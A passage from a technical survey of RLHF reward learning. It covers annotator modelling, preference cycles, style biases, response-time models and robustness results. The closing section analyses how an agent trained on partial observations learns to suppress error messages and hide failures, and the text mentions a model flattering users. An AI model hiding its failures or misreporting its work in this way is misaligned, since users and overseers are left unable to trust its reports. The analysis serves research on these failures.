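Setting the derivatives to zero gives 2r_A − r_B = 2ε and 2r_B − r_A = 4ε, so r_A = 8ε/3 and r_B = 10ε/3. The learned reward therefore ranks B above A, although most annotators prefer A to B, most prefer A to C and most prefer B to C.

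The reversal does not depend on the approximation. With ε = 0.4, minimising the exact cross-entropy gives rewards of about 0.98 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C.

| Comparison | True gap | β | Annotators choose the first | Learned reward predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | 0.4 | 60% | 47% |
| A over C | 2 | 0.2 | 60% | 73% |
| B over C | 1 | 2 | 88% | 75% |

At the optimum of the Bradley–Terry fit, each response's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. When annotators compare every pair equally often, the fit therefore ranks responses by their average win rate. A wins 60% of its comparisons. B wins 40% against A and 88% against C, for an average of 64%. The fit ranks B above A because annotators can so easily see B's advantage over C.

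### The answer depends on which pairs annotators compare

The shares ρ_ij are part of the definition of r†, so a different choice of comparisons produces a different reward from the same annotators. In the example, the projection formula gives

r_A − r_B = ε − 5ε/(1 + ρ_AB/ρ_AC + ρ_AB/ρ_BC).

| Share of A–B | Share of A–C | Share of B–C | Learned reward of A | Learned reward of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
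| 0% | 50% | 50% | ε | 5ε |
| 33% | 33% | 33% | 2.7ε | 3.3ε |
| 50% | 25% | 25% | 3ε | 3ε |
| 80% | 10% | 10% | 3.4ε | 2.6ε |
| 45% | 10% | 45% | 4.5ε | 4.2ε |

If annotators compare A with C as often as B with C, the learned ranking is right only when more than half of all comparisons are between A and B. Making A–C comparisons rare also produces the right ranking. If annotators chose according to the Bradley–Terry model, the choice of pairs would affect only how quickly the estimates converge, provided the comparisons still connected all three responses.

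*Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues, 2026) avoids this dependence by defining scores directly from the choice probabilities. One score uses the same projection with equal weight on every pair, however often annotators compared it. Another, the Borda score, is a response's average win rate. Both still put B first here. A third, rank centrality, is the share of time a random walk spends on each response. The walk always moves to a different response, chosen with probability proportional to how often annotators prefer it to the current one. With ε = 0.4, the shares are 39% for A, 35% for B and 26% for C, which is the right order. But Frauen and colleagues note that no ranking method is best by every standard, and nothing in the choice probabilities indicates that rank centrality is the right one here.

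### Cycles in Chatbot Arena votes

The three solutions are an invented example, so Xing looked for cycles in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous answers from two language models. The items in these cycles are models instead of single responses. From 57,477 votes on 64 models, Xing dropped the 31% that were ties and kept pairs of models with at least 100 decisive votes. This left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of 32 models, with 43 independent cycles to test.

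The projection splits the log-odds into a part that some set of scores fits and a cyclic part that no scores can fit. The cyclic share is the fraction of the total squared log-odds, weighted by the number of votes, that comes from the cyclic part. It is 31% in the example of the three solutions and 4.2% in the Arena votes.

Some of that must be noise, because even voters who followed the Bradley–Terry model exactly would produce uneven percentages in a finite sample. To estimate how much, Xing fitted a Bradley–Terry model to the votes, simulated new votes from it 2,000 times and measured the cyclic share each time. The simulated share averaged 2.5%, and was rarely 4.2% or more (p = 0.008).

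So no single score per model fully explains the votes, but using one loses little information. The best scores lose 0.0034 bits per comparison. Xing attributes about 0.0013 of that to real misfit and the rest to noise. In the example of the three solutions with ε = 0.4, the loss is about 0.06 bits. Even when the average loss is small, the order of two models with nearly equal scores can be reversed.

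Xing does not claim that limited attention caused the cycles. The votes combine many prompts and people, which can itself create cycles, and the website chose which models to pair. The result was similar when Xing required 50 or 200 votes per pair, but counting ties as half a win for each side weakened it to p = 0.06. Among topics, the excess was largest for coding prompts, at 8.1% against an expected 4.5%, though this was not statistically significant (p = 0.088). Xing considers this suggestive because code is hard to evaluate, but mathematics is also hard to evaluate, and votes on mathematical prompts showed no excess.

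The test is also difficult to run on RLHF data, because it needs many votes on every pair in a cycle and a typical preference dataset has one label per pair. Rankings like those from the InstructGPT contractors do not help, because one person's ranking cannot contain a cycle. Cycles between models are probably also smaller than cycles between individual responses, because they are averaged over thousands of prompts.

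### Errors that pass the cycle test

A dataset with no cycles can still lead to the wrong reward. The table sorts departures from the Bradley–Terry model by their effect when labels are unlimited.

| What annotators do | Log-odds of i over j | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| Respond equally sharply to every difference | β(R*_i − R*_j) | βR*, a change of scale |
| Also have a stable taste b for some feature | β(R*_i − R*_j) + b_i − b_j | βR* + b, which includes the taste |
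| Respond more sharply to some differences than to others | β_ij(R*_i − R*_j) | A projection that depends on the pairs compared and can reverse rankings |

Uniform noise is harmless only if it has the same effect as lowering β. Random answers at a fixed rate have nearly that effect when reward gaps are small, but they compress large gaps. An annotator who answers at random 10% of the time never picks the better response more than 95% of the time, so the log-odds never exceed about 2.9. Suppose four responses W, X, Y and Z have rewards of 10, 9, 8 and 0, and annotators compare only W with Z, Y with Z, and X with Y. The fit puts W and Y both about 2.9 above Z, and X another 0.9 above Y. X therefore ranks above W, although W has the higher reward. The three comparisons form no cycle, so the test cannot detect the mistake.

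Annotation noise also may not average out. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that stressful working conditions could shift many annotators' judgements in the same direction. Shifts that were independent and centred on zero would act as ordinary noise, but a persistent shift would bias the learned reward. They have a plan for testing this hypothesis but have not yet tested it.

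A stable taste is harder to detect because the learned reward fits the choices perfectly. Suppose annotators follow the Bradley–Terry model except that a bulleted list adds 1.5 to a response's appeal, and only B has one. The learned rewards for A, B and C are then 2, 2.5 and 0, and annotators choose A over B 38% of the time, exactly as the reward model predicts. Whether the added 1.5 is an error depends on what R* is meant to measure. If lists help readers, part of it belongs in R*.

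Such a taste can appear even in data without annotators. Pukdee and colleagues show that the Bradley–Terry model fits exactly whenever the chosen and rejected responses to a prompt are independent draws from two distributions, p₊ and p₋. The learned reward is then log(p₊(y|x)/p₋(y|x)). For example, a developer might always label a strong model's answer as better than a weak model's. If the strong model uses lists in 60% of its answers and the weak one in 20%, independently of everything else they write, a list raises the learned reward by log 6, or about 1.8, although nobody has judged whether lists are any good. Pukdee and colleagues warn that the Bradley–Terry model may be wrong for datasets in which someone made the chosen response by editing the rejected one, since the two are then not independent.

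### Length and format in real reward models

Votes for chatbots correlate with style. In *RSI Arena*, a 2026 comparison of ten AI agents, a ranking model that included style gave weights of 0.29 to list items, 0.22 to bold text and 0.17 to length. Headings had no effect. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) found that bold text and a varied vocabulary were the most stable correlates of winning in a French chatbot arena. Including style in the ranking model estimates the taste b separately, so it can be left out of the scores. But the votes are observational. A good writer may use both a richer vocabulary and better arguments, and the ranking model then has to divide the effect on votes between them.

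Experiments that change only one feature are more informative. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, had a language model rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature at a time, such as list formatting or jargon. They showed the pairs to reward models, AI judges and people. In the reward models' training data, when only one of two answers had a list, that answer was preferred 65.5% of the time. On the rewritten pairs, the models preferred the version with a list 89.5% of the time.

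This need not be exaggeration. A preference rate of 65.5% corresponds to a bonus of 0.64 in log-odds. A reward model that learned exactly this bonus would score the list higher in every pair that differed in nothing else, because its scores are not random. The people who judged the rewritten pairs also preferred lists about as often as the reward models did. The reward models therefore seem to have learned a real preference for lists fairly accurately.

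Jargon is different, because the reward models disagreed with the majority of people on more than half of the rewritten pairs, even though the response with jargon won 54.4% of the training pairs in which only one response had it. In natural text, jargon often accompanies other features that people may like, such as expertise, and a reward model can easily learn to reward the jargon instead. Across the five features that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested, the presence of the feature had an average correlation of 0.36 with the choices of a strong reward model and −0.12 with those of people.

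Developers have known about length bias for years, and some have now overcorrected. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested how often five reward models scored a correct answer to a school mathematics problem above an incorrect one. The incorrect answer was about 184 words long, and the correct answer was about 171 words long, or about 477 when padded. An older model did better when the correct answer was padded. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the data to remove the preference for length, did worse, and sometimes scored the shorter wrong answer above the padded correct one. All five models also scored a wrong answer lower when it began with "I'm not entirely sure". When the correct answer began with those words, accuracy fell by 22.6% on average.

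Reward models also predict votes poorly when people vote against the usual style. In *BiasReducer*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) collected Arena pairs in which style and the human vote conflicted, for instance because the person chose the shorter or plainer answer. Five reward models agreed with the votes on between 20% and 51% of these pairs. Selecting pairs this way also selects careless votes, so even a perfect reward model would score below its usual accuracy. But the selection cannot fully explain the low agreement, because the researchers raised one model's agreement from 20% to 56% just by adjusting its last layer to depend less on features such as length and confidence.

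Correcting a bias toward one feature may shift the bias to another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out that features such as length are partly informative about quality and correlated with one another, so preference data alone may not distinguish an irrelevant feature from a relevant one. When they penalised length during training, a small language model gave shorter answers but became overconfident and less accurate on factual questions. Of 30 published methods for reducing such biases, they found none whose evaluation could show that the method had removed a bias instead of shifting it to another feature. A later section covers how a trained model exploits errors in its reward, including by flattering users.

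### Close or hidden?

A richer model that estimates rewards, attention and habits together cannot solve these problems from labels alone because, as shown earlier, any rewards can fit the same choices if η takes suitable values. More labels or a larger neural network would not help, and a Bayesian prior would only replace the missing information with an assumption.

The ambiguity matters most when annotators split evenly. Xing distinguishes comparisons that are "hard because close", where the responses are about equally good, from those that are "hard because hidden", where one is much better but annotators don't notice. The Bradley–Terry model assigns a small reward gap in both cases. Hidden differences worry Xing more because a harmful answer that looks helpful produces the same even split.

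Low attention also makes labels much less informative, even for someone who knows β. Suppose one response is better by 1 and we want to identify it with at most a 5% chance of error. Xing's bound requires at least 4 labels when β = 1 and at least 325 when β = 0.1, and no number is enough when β = 0.

### What response times add

Additional measurements can resolve part of the ambiguity. Psychologists often describe decisions with the drift-diffusion model, in which evidence for one option or the other accumulates with random fluctuations until it reaches a threshold. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, use a simple version. If evidence accumulates at an average rate equal to the reward gap g, and the person decides when it reaches +a or −a, then

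P(first option) = σ(2ag) and average time = a tanh(ag)/g.

With a = 1/2, the first formula is the Bradley–Terry model. Counting a choice of the first option as +1 and of the second as −1, the two formulas together give

g = a × (average choice)/(average time).

Decision times are especially useful for measuring large gaps. Telling a gap of 4.6 from one of 6.9 takes thousands of labels with choices alone, but the average decision times in the model are 0.107 and 0.072 units, a difference of a third. Sawarni and colleagues prove that, for linear rewards, the variance of the estimates grows exponentially with the size of the rewards when the estimates use only choices, and far more slowly when they also use decision times.

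Kaufmann and colleagues rely on the same link between speed and strength of preference, but the model also shows what times leave open. In each of the following cases, annotators choose the better response 73% of the time:

| Case | True gap | Rate of evidence | Threshold a | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The responses are close | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 0.23 |
| Annotators hurry | 2 | 2 | 1/4 | 0.06 |
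| Half of the difference is hidden | 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 0.23 |

Hurried annotators can be identified from their response times because they decide four times as fast. But response times do not distinguish the first case from the third, because an annotator who misses a difference gathers evidence as slowly as one who has little difference to notice.

Xing is more optimistic about this, based on an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 judgements about which of two bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters set the angles, so they knew the true gap. Some participants were six times as sensitive to the gap as others. A single choice contained only 0.0001 bits of information about the size of the gap, while the response time contained 0.035 bits. Average times fell from 2.2 seconds for ties to 1.4 seconds for the largest gaps. But participants could see everything relevant to their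 judgement, so the experiment does not show that response times can reveal a flaw that annotators overlook. Xing also cautions that judging angles is a perceptual task, not a matter of preference. When annotators compare texts, they spend part of the response time reading, and Sawarni and colleagues note that this part may vary with the text.

Response times may also help when annotators have different rewards, a case covered in a later section. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) shows that a model given only choices cannot always adapt to a new kind of annotator, and that adding response times removes this limitation. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) gives each annotator a separate rate of evidence accumulation.

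### Better-informed judgements

Distinguishing close comparisons from those with hidden differences requires more careful evaluation. Developers could give annotators more time, access to sources or an AI assistant that points out possible flaws, and then see whether the votes change. If annotators still split evenly after checking everything, the responses are probably close. If 90% now prefer one, annotators missed something in the first round. Xing proposes experiments of this kind and argues that a method of assisting annotators is useful to the extent that it raises β on the comparisons that matter.

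Informed judgements are expensive, so developers might collect them for only some pairs. In the example of the three solutions with ε = 0.4, if informed annotators noticed all the differences as easily as ordinary annotators notice the mistake in C, their log-odds would be 2 for A over B, 4 for A over C and 2 for B over C. These pass the cycle test and put A first. Dividing the ordinary log-odds of 0.4, 0.4 and 2 by the informed ones gives 0.2, 0.1 and 1, which shows that ordinary annotators paid too little attention when comparing A with B and A with C. Developers could use these ratios to correct the labels on similar pairs, as long as annotators pay similar attention to those pairs.

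This calculation assumes that the informed annotators have no tastes of their own. If they also liked lists, their log-odds would still pass the cycle test, and the corrected reward would still include a bonus for lists. Developers would have to use the intended standard, not the labels, to decide how much of that bonus to keep.

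## How accurate does the annotator model have to be?

No annotator model will match people exactly, so it matters whether a nearly right model gives a nearly right reward. Most of the mathematics on this comes from inverse reinforcement learning, where the data are demonstrations (a person doing the task) instead of comparisons, and only some of it carries over to RLHF.

### A small deviation with a large effect

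*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) describes a reward by parameters θ and chooses the θ that makes the demonstrated actions most likely under an assumed model of the person. It measures error in the human model by the KL divergence between the person's real action probabilities and the assumed ones, and error in the reward by the squared distance between the fitted θ and the true one.

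Their negative result covers every task with continuous actions, such as steering. For any assumed model, any set of demonstrations and any ε > 0, there is a possible person whose behaviour diverges from the model by less than ε in every situation, but for whom the squared reward error is more than half the largest possible.

In their example, actions lie between 0 and 1, and the reward favours high actions when θ is near 1 and low actions when θ is near 0. Suppose the only demonstration is an action just below 1, so the fitted θ is close to 1. The person's true θ is close to 0, but they are a billion times as likely as the model predicts to choose an action in a tiny interval around the demonstrated one. If the interval is 10⁻¹² wide, the KL divergence is only about 0.01, and the person picks an action in that interval about once in 1,700 tries.

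The construction thus requires both a bizarre habit and a dataset that happens to include it. Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, and the construction would fail with a large, representative set of demonstrations.

### When the reward error stays in proportion

Their positive result is that, on average over datasets,

E‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) × E[KL(real behaviour ‖ assumed behaviour)],

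where θ̃ is the fitted parameter and θ* the true one. The right side averages over the situations the person actually encounters. The bound requires a single best-fitting θ and a condition called strong log-concavity: as θ varies, the logarithm of each action's probability must curve downwards at a rate of at least c everywhere. Roughly, an action that becomes less attractive as θ rises can't become attractive again later. Hong and colleagues give a navigation task that violates this, because going up is optimal when θ is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not in between.

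With unlimited data, the proof is short. Let L(θ) be the average loss under the assumed model, and let H be the loss of someone who predicts with the real probabilities. Then

(c/2)‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ L(θ*) − L(θ̃) ≤ L(θ*) − H.

The first step holds because L curves upwards from its minimum at θ̃, and the second because no model predicts better than the real probabilities. The last expression is the KL divergence. The argument doesn't depend on the data being demonstrations, so it also covers comparisons, with the pair of responses as the situation and the choice as the action. The curvature condition has to hold only for the assumed model. For the Bradley–Terry model and a single pair, c is the slope of the logistic curve, p(1 − p), at the larger of the true and fitted gaps.

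The table applies the bound to the case where annotators answer at random 10% of the time and the fitting procedure ignores this. It treats each pair separately, so the fitted gap in the first row is 0.89 rather than the 0.86 found earlier for three pairs together.

| True gap | Predicted choice of the better response | Actual choice | Fitted gap | Error | Largest error the bound allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
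| 1 | 73.1% | 70.8% | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 95.3% | 90.7% | 2.28 | 0.72 | 0.89 |
| 6 | 99.8% | 94.8% | 2.90 | 3.10 | 9.5 |

The guarantee is excellent for a gap of 1, but for a gap of 6, a five-percentage-point difference in behaviour removes more than half the gap, and the bound allows much larger errors. The bound on the squared error is proportional to the divergence, so developers would have to make the divergence four times smaller to halve the error.

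### Simulated and human demonstrators

Hong and colleagues tested whether natural biases behave like the good case or the bad one. In three gridworlds of 8 by 4 cells, a demonstrator could head for a goal worth 3 or stop at a nearer waypoint worth 1. Each move had a 30% chance of slipping in an unintended direction. The researchers tried to infer the goal's value, which they knew lay between 1 and 4. Some simulated demonstrators underestimated the chance of slipping, and others cared too little about later rewards. In both cases, the reward error rose less than proportionally with the divergence.

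The pattern was the same in the game Lunar Lander, where the unknown parameter was the position of the landing pad. The simulated demonstrators either misjudged the power of their engines or had not finished learning the game. Each dataset had 10,000 observations.

For the human test, ten people played Lunar Lander. They tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a policy to imitate the ten players and treated it as the real human. They then mixed more and more of this policy into a model of a near-optimal player. The reward error fell as the model improved. This is encouraging, but the test was easy because only one number had to be inferred and every improvement moved the model straight towards the true policy. A real improvement might fix one bias and leave another that the first had been cancelling.

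*Human irrationality* (2021) illustrates how much a wrong model of the human can distort the inferred reward. A short-sighted demonstrator walks to a poor reward nearby because a better one lies beyond the few steps they plan ahead. A method that assumes approximate rationality infers that the nearby reward is almost as good as the distant one. Across random environments and a driving task, inference was much worse when the method made such mistaken assumptions than when it modelled the irrationality correctly.

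### An exact definition of robustness

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask which errors in a model are harmless. As before, f(R) is the data the assumed model predicts for a reward R, but g(R) is now the data real people would produce. A method trained on g(R*) learns some r̂ with f(r̂) = g(R*). The model f is robust to g if, for every R*, every such r̂ is equivalent to R*. The definition also requires that f would succeed if it were correct, and that f could produce any data that g produces. Two rewards can count as equivalent if they have the same best policies or, more strictly, if they rank all policies in the same order.

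They prove that f is robust to g exactly when real people behave as f predicts for some reward equivalent to their true one. This gives the following results for the three standard models of demonstrators.

| Assumed demonstrator | Harmless errors if the best policies must be right | Harmless errors if the ranking of all policies must be right |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal: always takes a best action | None | None, and the method can fail even when the model is correct |
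| Boltzmann-rational: chooses actions with probability proportional to exp(β × expected return) | Any, as long as the best actions remain the most likely and every action is possible | Only a wrong β |
| Entropy-maximising: trades off reward against randomness in its own actions | No simple description | Only a wrong weight on randomness |

The table concerns demonstrations, but the definition covers any data that depend on a reward. Suppose annotators compare responses to the same prompt and developers fit the Bradley–Terry model. Two rewards rank all policies alike if they differ only by a positive scale factor and a constant for each prompt, so the only harmless error is a wrong β that is the same for every prompt. If the reward only has to identify the best response to each prompt, a consistent preference for lists is also harmless, provided it doesn't change which response ranks first.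 The definition doesn't cover annotators whose choices contain cycles, because no reward fits those choices exactly, and training produces the pseudo-true reward instead.

### Wrong discount rates and wrong dynamics

Exact equivalence is a strict standard because it treats a tiny error like a large one. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, therefore allow a STARC distance of up to ε between r̂ and R*. They scale the distance so that it is 0 when two rewards give the same ranking of policies and 1 when they give opposite rankings. Two unrelated rewards are about 0.5 apart.

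Even so, none of the three standard models is robust to a wrong discount rate for any ε below 0.5, however small the mistake. In the earlier courier robot example, the true rewards are 0 for reaching the depot, 10 for delivering from there and 6 for delivering directly. A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator with a discount rate of 0.9 values the depot route at 9 and direct delivery at 6. If we assume a rate of 0.89, rewards of 365 for reaching the depot, −400 for delivering from there and 6 for direct delivery fit the behaviour perfectly, because the depot route is still worth 365 − 0.89 × 400 = 9. But at the real rate it is worth 365 − 0.9 × 400 = 5, so direct delivery is better under the learned reward.

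This depends on enormous rewards that nearly cancel. If no reward could exceed 10 in size, the learned value of the depot route at the real rate would stay within 0.1 of 9. Skalse and Abate suggest limiting the possible rewards in some way like this, but caution that the limited set must still include the true reward.

A wrong model of the environment's dynamics has the same effect, for the same reason as in the frozen river example. In one of Skalse and Abate's examples, a demonstrator on a slippery grid behaves identically under two reward functions whose optimal directions would be opposite if the grid weren't slippery.

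Hong and colleagues had proved the milder result that a wrong discount rate changes behaviour at most in proportion to the error. But for five actions, rewards of up to 3 and discount rates of 0.98 and 0.97, their upper bound on the KL divergence is 500. Always taking one action diverges from choosing among five at random by only 1.6, so the bound is too loose to be useful here.

These two problems do not arise when annotators compare single responses, since there are no later steps to discount and no next state to predict. They would arise if annotators compared long conversations or an agent's work over many steps.

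### Why the two groups disagree

Skalse and Abate also prove that no continuous model is robust to small changes in behaviour, for any ε below 1. A similar failure can occur with comparisons. If A's reward is 0.01 higher than B's, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that annotators choose A 50.25% of the time. If a slight bias lowers this to 49.75%, the learned reward ranks B first. Requiring large rewards doesn't help, since rewards of 100.01 and 100 still differ by only 0.01.

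This error is tiny by Hong and colleagues' measure, because the gap has moved by only 0.02, but it is the largest possible by the STARC distance, because the learned reward reverses the only ranking. Skalse and Abate also object that Hong and colleagues assume a unique best-fitting reward, which rules out the courier example, and that they do not establish how often log-concavity holds.

For comparisons of responses, the disagreement is less serious than it looks, because confusing two responses of similar quality does little harm. But when the difference is large and hidden from the annotator, the Bradley–Terry model is not even approximately correct, and neither result gives reason to trust the learned reward.

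### Judging decisions instead of rewards

When annotators compare clips of behaviour, it also matters which quantity they compare. The usual assumption is that they prefer the clip with the higher sum of rewards. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people instead judge a clip by its regret, meaning how far its actions fall short of the best available ones. (Here regret belongs to a clip, not to a trained policy.) If V*(s) is the best return obtainable from state s, and chance plays no part, then

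regret = V*(start) − (sum of rewards in the clip + V*(end)).

The probability of preferring clip 1 is σ(regret₂ − regret₁).

Suppose a robot loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal. Two clips each start with the robot five steps from the goal. It moves two steps towards the goal in one clip and two steps away in the other.

| | Towards the goal | Away from the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of rewards | −2 | −2 |
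| V* at the start | −5 | −5 |
| V* at the end | −3 | −7 |
| Regret | 0 | 4 |

The summed-reward model predicts that annotators would split evenly between the clips. The regret model predicts that 98% would prefer the clip in which the robot approaches the goal, as most people surely would. The two models can also predict opposite preferences. Knox and colleagues describe one car speeding towards a wall that it has not yet hit and another escaping a crash with a scrape. Summed reward favours the first car, which has the higher total so far, while regret favours the second.

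If annotators choose based on regret, unlimited comparisons of every possible pair of clips also determine which policies are optimal, even if the annotators never make mistakes. This isn't guaranteed if they choose based on summed reward, partly because adding a constant to the reward at every step doesn't affect comparisons of equal-length clips. Under the regret model, such a constant changes annotators' choices if it changes which actions are best. However, the regret model makes the strong assumption that annotators can recognise the best behaviour when they see it.

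Knox and colleagues tested the models on human preferences using a delivery game on a 10 by 10 grid. Moves cost money, reaching the destination earned $50 and hitting a sheep lost $50. Participants learned these values and then compared pairs of short clips. After the researchers removed people who had misunderstood the game, 1,812 preferences from 50 participants remained. On held-out choices, the summed-reward model had a cross-entropy of 0.62 and the regret model 0.57, compared with 0.69 for guessing.

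Regret was clearly the better predictor, but neither model predicted well. A loss of 0.57 corresponds to giving people's actual answers a typical probability of 57%. The regret model produced a near-optimal policy more often when trained on roughly 20 to 90 preferences, but both models always did with about 180 or more. However, the researchers had collected some of the pairs specifically to help the summed-reward model, which did worse than random driving without them.

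### Reading regret as reward

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, point out that the standard and regret models have the same form. This may explain why the standard method has worked so well even if people judge by regret. Each model adds up the scores of the steps and applies the logistic function to the difference between the totals. Fitting the standard model to regret-based choices therefore recovers the negative regret of each step, known as the optimal advantage. In the example, a step towards the goal gets 0 and a step away gets −2, although the true reward is −1 for both.

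Using the exact optimal advantage as the reward is harmless in the original environment. The best action in every state scores 0 and every other action scores less, so a policy maximises the total only by always acting optimally. This reward may even speed up training, because the robot learns immediately whether a step was good, without having to reach the goal first.

Comparisons of equal-length clips don't determine the constant added to every score, so the learned scores could be wrong by a constant, such as 1.5 for a step towards the goal and −0.5 for a step away. A robot that walks back and forth then earns 1 point per round trip, so it scores more by never finishing. Knox and colleagues recommend taking the highest-scoring action in each state, which still leads to the goal. The learned scores also depend on the best route for one particular map. If roadworks later block that route,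 driving at the barrier still scores 0, while every step of a detour that used to be a bad choice scores below 0.

For single answers from a language model, regret and summed reward predict the same choices, because both responses start from the same prompt and end the episode, so V* cancels. In a longer conversation, their predictions can differ. A clarifying question has little immediate value, but an annotator may prefer it because it makes a good answer likely on the next turn. Knox and colleagues note that developers often treat the score for such a turn as if nothing followed it. That is a mistake if the score is a reward, but not if it is an advantage, because an advantage already accounts for later turns.

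### What annotators believe about the system

Regret compares a clip with perfect behaviour, but the system may never behave perfectly. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, propose that annotators judge actions by what they expect this system to do next. For example, a short road along a cliff is the best route for a perfect driver but dangerous for a clumsy one. An annotator who overestimates how well the car drives will prefer the clip on the cliff road, and training may then produce a car that takes this road and falls off.

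Dandekar and colleagues prove a bound for a simple case in which the annotator chooses between single steps without noise and the trained policy follows every choice. If the annotator's estimate of each action's value is within δ of what it would be under the beliefs that lead to the best trained policy, the expected return falls by at most δ/(1 − γ), which is 10δ when γ = 0.9.

They also simulated annotators in a 7 by 7 grid with a goal and two cliffs. The agent sometimes acted at random, and the annotators assumed a rate for this that could be wrong. The table gives the average return after training.

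| Randomness the annotators assumed | Actual 0% | Actual 10% | Actual 30% | Actual 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
| 10% | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| 30% | 1.71 | −0.88 | −3.70 | −8.18 |
| 50% | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | −7.36 |

Annotators with correct beliefs about the agent got the best result in three of the four columns. The exception was an actual rate of 10%, where annotators who assumed a perfect agent did better. Underestimating a perfect agent cut the return by more than half, while overestimating a clumsy one reduced it comparatively little.

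Real annotators seem to have such beliefs. Dandekar and colleagues showed some participants a video of a simulated car driving safely, others a video of it crashing, and a third group no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips in which the car drove legally, but either fast or cautiously. Among the 138 people analysed, those who had seen the crash made more cautious choices than those who had seen safe driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from the people who had seen no video. The analysis also used only answers given with extreme confidence, so the effect on ordinary labels could differ.

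### Changing the model or changing the annotator

All these proposals fit the model to people. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried the reverse. They taught participants the rewards of a task and then attempted to change how people turned those rewards into choices, in three ways:

- **Showing the numbers.** Participants saw each clip's summed reward or regret. Their choices closely followed whichever model the researchers had targeted. Developers can't do this in practice because it requires the true reward, but it shows that people can apply either rule when they have the information.
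- **Training.** Participants learned to judge by one of the two quantities and then worked without the numbers. This also produced close agreement. When they had to apply the training to a new task, however, agreement with one of the models disappeared, possibly because the procedure was too tiring.
- **Changing the question.** Only the wording differed. This is the cheapest method, but it had significant effects only for certain models in certain settings.

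Changing the annotator lets developers choose a rule for its useful properties, such as identifiability or simple computation, instead of trying to describe every quirk of human judgement. It can also reduce differences between annotators that no single model would capture. A better model can use existing labels and requires no extra work from annotators. However, fitting the regret model requires estimating the best possible behaviour under each candidate reward, which takes a lot of computation in large environments.

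Training may also lead annotators to follow the instructions instead of their own values, a risk that these experiments could not measure. The researchers had taught participants the true reward, so any change in their choices had to come from how they applied it. When the reward is unknown, developers cannot easily tell whether annotators are expressing their values more accurately or just following the instructions. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite studies in which annotators overrode their own judgement because they knew their answers would train a system.

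For tasks with many steps, a sensible compromise is to tell annotators whether to judge decisions or outcomes, show them what the current system can do, and fit a model that matches those instructions. Practice tasks with known rewards can show whether annotators follow the instructions. This helps less for single answers from a language model, because the competing annotator models make the same predictions. The larger errors in that case come from flaws that annotators miss and tastes that the developers did not intend, and teaching annotators a different rule for comparing scores would not correct either.

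## What happens when annotators cannot see everything that matters?

Annotators can miss mistakes by skimming a solution, but some mistakes don't appear in what they are shown. When an AI agent installs software, searches the web or edits a large codebase, annotators usually see only a log or a final report. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) worked out what RLHF learns from annotators with this limited view.

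### Learning how good a trajectory looks

In their model, each trajectory s produces an observation O(s), such as a log. An annotator who sees the observation o forms a belief B(s|o), which gives a probability to every trajectory that might lie behind it. The annotator then values the observation at the expected return under this belief,

v(o) = Σ B(s|o) G(s),

where G(s) is the true return and the sum runs over trajectories. Choices follow the Bradley–Terry model applied to these values. With β = 1, the annotator prefers o₁ to o₂ with probability σ(v(o₁) − v(o₂)).

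Standard RLHF ignores beliefs and treats each choice as a choice between trajectories. It looks for a learned return Ĝ that predicts the same probabilities, which again requires equal differences:

Ĝ(s₁) − Ĝ(s₂) = v(O(s₁)) − v(O(s₂))

for every pair, so Ĝ(s) = v(O(s)) plus a constant. With unlimited comparisons, the method therefore learns how good a trajectory looks to the annotator, not how good it is. The derivation assumes that a trajectory always produces the same observation and that the reward model can give any score to any trajectory.

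Suppose an agent tries to install a program. Success is worth 6, and a failure with an error message is worth −5. The agent can also hide a failure by suppressing the error message, which is worth −6 because the user discovers the failure later. Successes and hidden failures both leave a log without errors. An annotator who sees such a log believes it has an 80% chance of being a success and a 20% chance of being a hidden failure, so the annotator's expected value for the log is 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × (−6) = 3.6.

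| Outcome | True return | Learned return |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 6 | 3.6 |
| Visible failure | −5 | −5 |
| Hidden failure | −6 | 3.6 |

The hidden failure's true reward is 1 lower than the visible failure's, but the learned reward scores it 8.6 higher. Annotators who see only the logs choose the hidden failure 99.98% of the time, though they would choose it only 27% of the time if they knew what had happened.

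The annotators' belief about hidden failures can be accurate for the training data and still produce a reward that favours hiding them. Suppose half of all installations fail, and the agent that produced the training data hid a quarter of its failures. Then 20% of its error-free logs conceal a failure, as the annotators believe. Training against the learned reward produces an agent that hides every failure, which makes the annotators' belief wrong. This agent has an average true return of 0 and a learned return of 3.6, while an agent that reports every error has an average true return of 0.5 and a learned return of −0.7. The learned reward would favour honest reporting only if annotators believed that more than 92% of error-free logs concealed a failure.

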